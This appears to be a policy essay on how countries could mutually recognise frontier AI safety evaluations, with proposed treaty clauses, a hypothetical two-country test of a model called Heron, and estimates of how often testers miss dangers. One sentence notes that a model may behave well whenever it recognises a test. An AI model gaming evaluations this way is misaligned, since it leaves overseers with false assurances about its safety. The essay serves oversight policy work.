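| Basis of comparison | Fix the tasks, scoring, minimum effort and acceptable margin | Trade practice in food; Thurnherr and colleagues also want consistent measures |
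| Witnessed and repeated tests | Let the accepting country watch some tests and repeat a sample | Trade practice |
| Incident notice | Set contact points and deadlines for warnings | Qiao and colleagues |
| Expiry | End acceptance after six months, or sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change | Qiao and colleagues propose reviews of major updates; automatic expiry is an inference |
| Suspension | Let a country stop relying on an institute immediately | Trade practice |
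| Right to refuse | Let a country reject any result if it gives reasons | Trade practice, including an aviation example from Trager and colleagues |

Separate annexes would let countries accept each other's evaluations of cyberattack capabilities while they were still negotiating about biological ones. In the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, the telecommunications annex kept working after the electrical safety annex broke down. Each annex would also have to define which models it covered. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

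The agreement should require every result to identify the exact model version the institute tested. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers that signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Tests of such versions measure capability but not safeguards, so an accepting country would also need results for the public version.

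A basis of comparison works only if both sides can see it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models under "unspecified criteria". The parties to an agreement could withhold the test questions from the public, but they would have to show each other the criteria.

How much testing an accepting country may repeat is harder to decide. Trager and colleagues describe a system run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods. Certification bodies review one another, and countries may not retest a product. This ban stops governments from using extra tests to obstruct trade. A similar ban would be premature for frontier models, because institutes that ran the same benchmark have sometimes got different scores until they compared their code.

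Reading a sample of transcripts would be a less laborious alternative. If a software fault had caused a foreign institute to mark 10% of answers wrongly, a random sample of 30 transcripts would include at least one such answer about 96% of the time. The sample would reveal weak elicitation less easily, because a transcript shows what the evaluators tried but not what a better prompt would have achieved.

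Qiao and colleagues suggest contact points, criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding, but don't say how long those should be. An agreement could require a warning within 24 hours if lives were at risk. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a guide to interpreting incident reports, because two institutions may define an incident differently. The duty to warn should also cover mistakes in testing. If an institute found that its scoring software had been faulty for a month, its partners would need to know which results to discard.

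Suspension is complicated because a country may already have admitted several models based on one institute's work. Withdrawing them all could harm hospitals and companies that depend on them, so the country might keep them available while it checks them, starting with the most capable. A government should also have to give notice before cutting off a partner's access to models or data, as the United States did to Britain in September 2026.

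Aviation offers a precedent for the right to refuse. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments and can ban a country's airlines from the United States. An AI agreement should require governments to give written reasons for a refusal. Otherwise a government could reject foreign results just to protect its own developers.

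### One model, two countries

Suppose a developer in country A plans to offer a model called Heron through its website. Country A has a large AI institute. Country B's regulator can set conditions on a model's use, but the country has only three testers. Both countries have signed the agreement, and both require stronger safeguards if a model can solve at least 40 of 100 shared hacking tasks.

The developer gives A's institute access to Heron six weeks before the planned release. The institute runs Heron five times on every task, with at least the token budget the agreement specifies. One of B's testers watches part of the work by video. After four weeks, A reports that Heron solved 31% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 35%. A sends B the score, the settings and the transcripts over a secure channel.

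In an earlier joint exercise, A's scores were up to three points lower than B's, so B adds three points to the top of the interval around the 31% and gets 38%. That is still below 40%, so B accepts that Heron doesn't need the stronger safeguards. B's testers also read 30 transcripts and find no scoring errors.

The testers spend the remaining two weeks on questions that A had no reason to ask. They find that Heron's filters miss 2% of harmful requests in English but 12% in B's main language. The regulator lets the developer release Heron in B once it has fixed the filters. A's institute had done nothing wrong, because the agreement didn't require it to test that language.

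Three months later, the developer gives Heron a tool that lets it control other computer programs and work for several days. The model's parameters haven't changed, so a cryptographic fingerprint of them would still match. But Heron can now do things it couldn't do in the original test. Under the agreement, adding the tool ends B's acceptance for the updated version, but people in B can keep using the old one.

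A's institute repeats the 100 tasks. The updated Heron solves 39%, with an interval from 35% to 43%. The agreement allows A and B to reach different decisions on this result. A looks only at the central estimate, which is below 40%, and lets the update go ahead. B applies its usual adjustment, gets 46% and requires stronger safeguards before it will allow the update.

The developer then adds account checks and limits how long Heron can work without approval. Qiao and colleagues recommend retesting after such a correction. A's institute tests the safeguards, and B accepts the results, again after checking a sample.

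The agreement would give B less protection if Heron were an open-weight model. People could download it and add the same tool without telling either government. B couldn't suspend the copies, so it would need a wider safety margin from the start. The first test would also have to include the most powerful tools that B could reasonably expect users to add.

### What a second tester adds

If B relies on A's cyber test, it gives up the chance to find a danger that A missed. Suppose each institute fails to recognise a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, testing in both countries would miss about four of every 100 dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), while relying on A alone would miss about 20.

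In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. The chance that both institutes miss a danger is

m² + ρm(1 - m)

where m is each institute's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0 means that the mistakes are independent, and 1 means that the institutes always miss the same models.

| Correlation | Dangerous models that both miss, out of 100 | Extra misses if B relies on A |
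|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Nobody knows the correlation for frontier models. It is likely to be high if both institutes use the same benchmarks and the same AI judge, or if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The institutes can also make the same mistakes if they rely on the same information from the developer, as happened in the reviews of the 737 MAX. B therefore loses little by dropping a test that closely copies A's, but much more by dropping one that works differently.

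Adding a second tester also increases the number of false alarms. If each institute wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and one flag is enough to delay a release, two independent institutes would delay 19% of safe models.

In the best-known case of two governments testing the same unreleased models, CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 in 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude. The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software development and safeguards, but the biology results came only from the US institute.

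For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development. The second tester's clearest contribution was therefore a wider range of tests. These exercises can't show how often one institute catches a danger that the other misses, because both would have to test for the same danger separately. A third country would have found only one published opinion on Claude's biological abilities.

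It would also have had to wait for that opinion. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests done before the model's release on 22 October, but the institutes didn't publish the results until 19 November. A country that wanted to decide before people started using the model would have needed to get the results privately.

The Claude tests also support the expiry clause. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* highlights how well the model performed once testers gave it bioinformatics tools, programs for analysing biological data. A result from a test without such tools could become outdated as soon as a developer added them.

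### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

If every country accepted a clearance from any institute in the agreement, developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Suppose five institutes each had an independent 20% chance of missing the danger in a dangerous model. A developer that could try all five and report only the best result would have a 1 - 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of getting the model cleared. An agreement meant to reduce duplicate testing could therefore make testing much less reliable.

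Institutes might also become more lenient to attract developers. A government that wants a developer to build data centres in its country may not want its institute to be the strictest. If testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an institute's findings can also withhold its next model.

The simplest safeguard is to stop developers from choosing which institute evaluates their models. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend clear policies on who evaluates which systems, and an agreement could assign an institute to each model in advance. Always using the institute in the developer's home country would be convenient, but that country's government may want the company to succeed. Random assignment would avoid that bias, though some institutes lack the staff or computing power to test every kind of model.

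Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy that countries use when they control exports of sensitive technology, which prevents a buyer from shopping around for a country willing to sell. Adapted to evaluations, the policy would require an institute to consult its partners before clearing a model that one of them had flagged. This would work only if institutes knew about each other's findings, so developers would have to register every test before it began and share the results of tests they abandoned.

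These rules would bind only the countries that signed. Trager and colleagues propose pressing the others to join by restricting trade with uncertified countries. Most governments have so far been unwilling to go that far over AI. A smaller group of countries could instead agree to ignore clearances issued outside the group.

### Tests that nobody runs

The best argument for recognition is that it would free scarce experts to look for dangers that nobody currently tests for. Belfield expects developers to resist repeated testing that produces the same evidence, and suggests that institutes could specialise.

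The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Developers also rarely do safety training in languages other than English. An institute in Kenya or South Korea might learn more by testing a model in local languages than by repeating an English-language test from London.

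Specialising can catch more dangerous models than repeating the same test. Suppose 100 models have a danger that A already tests for, another 100 have an equally serious danger that nobody tests for, and each institute misses 20% of the models with the danger it tests for. If B repeats A's test and the institutes' mistakes are independent, together they miss four models with the first danger and all 100 with the second, a total of 104. If B tests for the second danger instead, each institute misses 20, a total of 40.

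Specialising can be better even if the second danger is less common than the first. If the second danger is r times as common, repeating A's test leaves 4 + 100r dangerous models undetected, while specialising leaves 20 + 20r. Specialising therefore leaves fewer undetected when r is greater than 0.2. Above that threshold, B should usually look for the neglected danger, provided it is as harmful as the familiar one.

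The comparison assumes that B can test for the neglected danger as well as A tests for the familiar one, which may be too optimistic for a new kind of test. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that specialisation can leave one partner worse off if the other's results are useful only in the country that produced them. For example, B might develop an excellent test for its own language that is of no use to A, though A could still benefit if B also did some of the biology work.

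The benefit also depends on what B does with the time it saves. B's finance ministry might treat recognition as a reason to cut the institute's budget, leaving B with fewer tests and no new ones. The agreement could guard against this by requiring each member to contribute at least one evaluation a year that no other member runs.

B's staff would also need practice to keep their cyber testing skills, so B could fully repeat A's evaluation for one model in five. If it chose those models at random and the institutes' mistakes were independent, the overall miss rate would fall only from 20% to 16.8%. B would do better to repeat the evaluations of models that scored just below the threshold, where a second result is most likely to change its decision.
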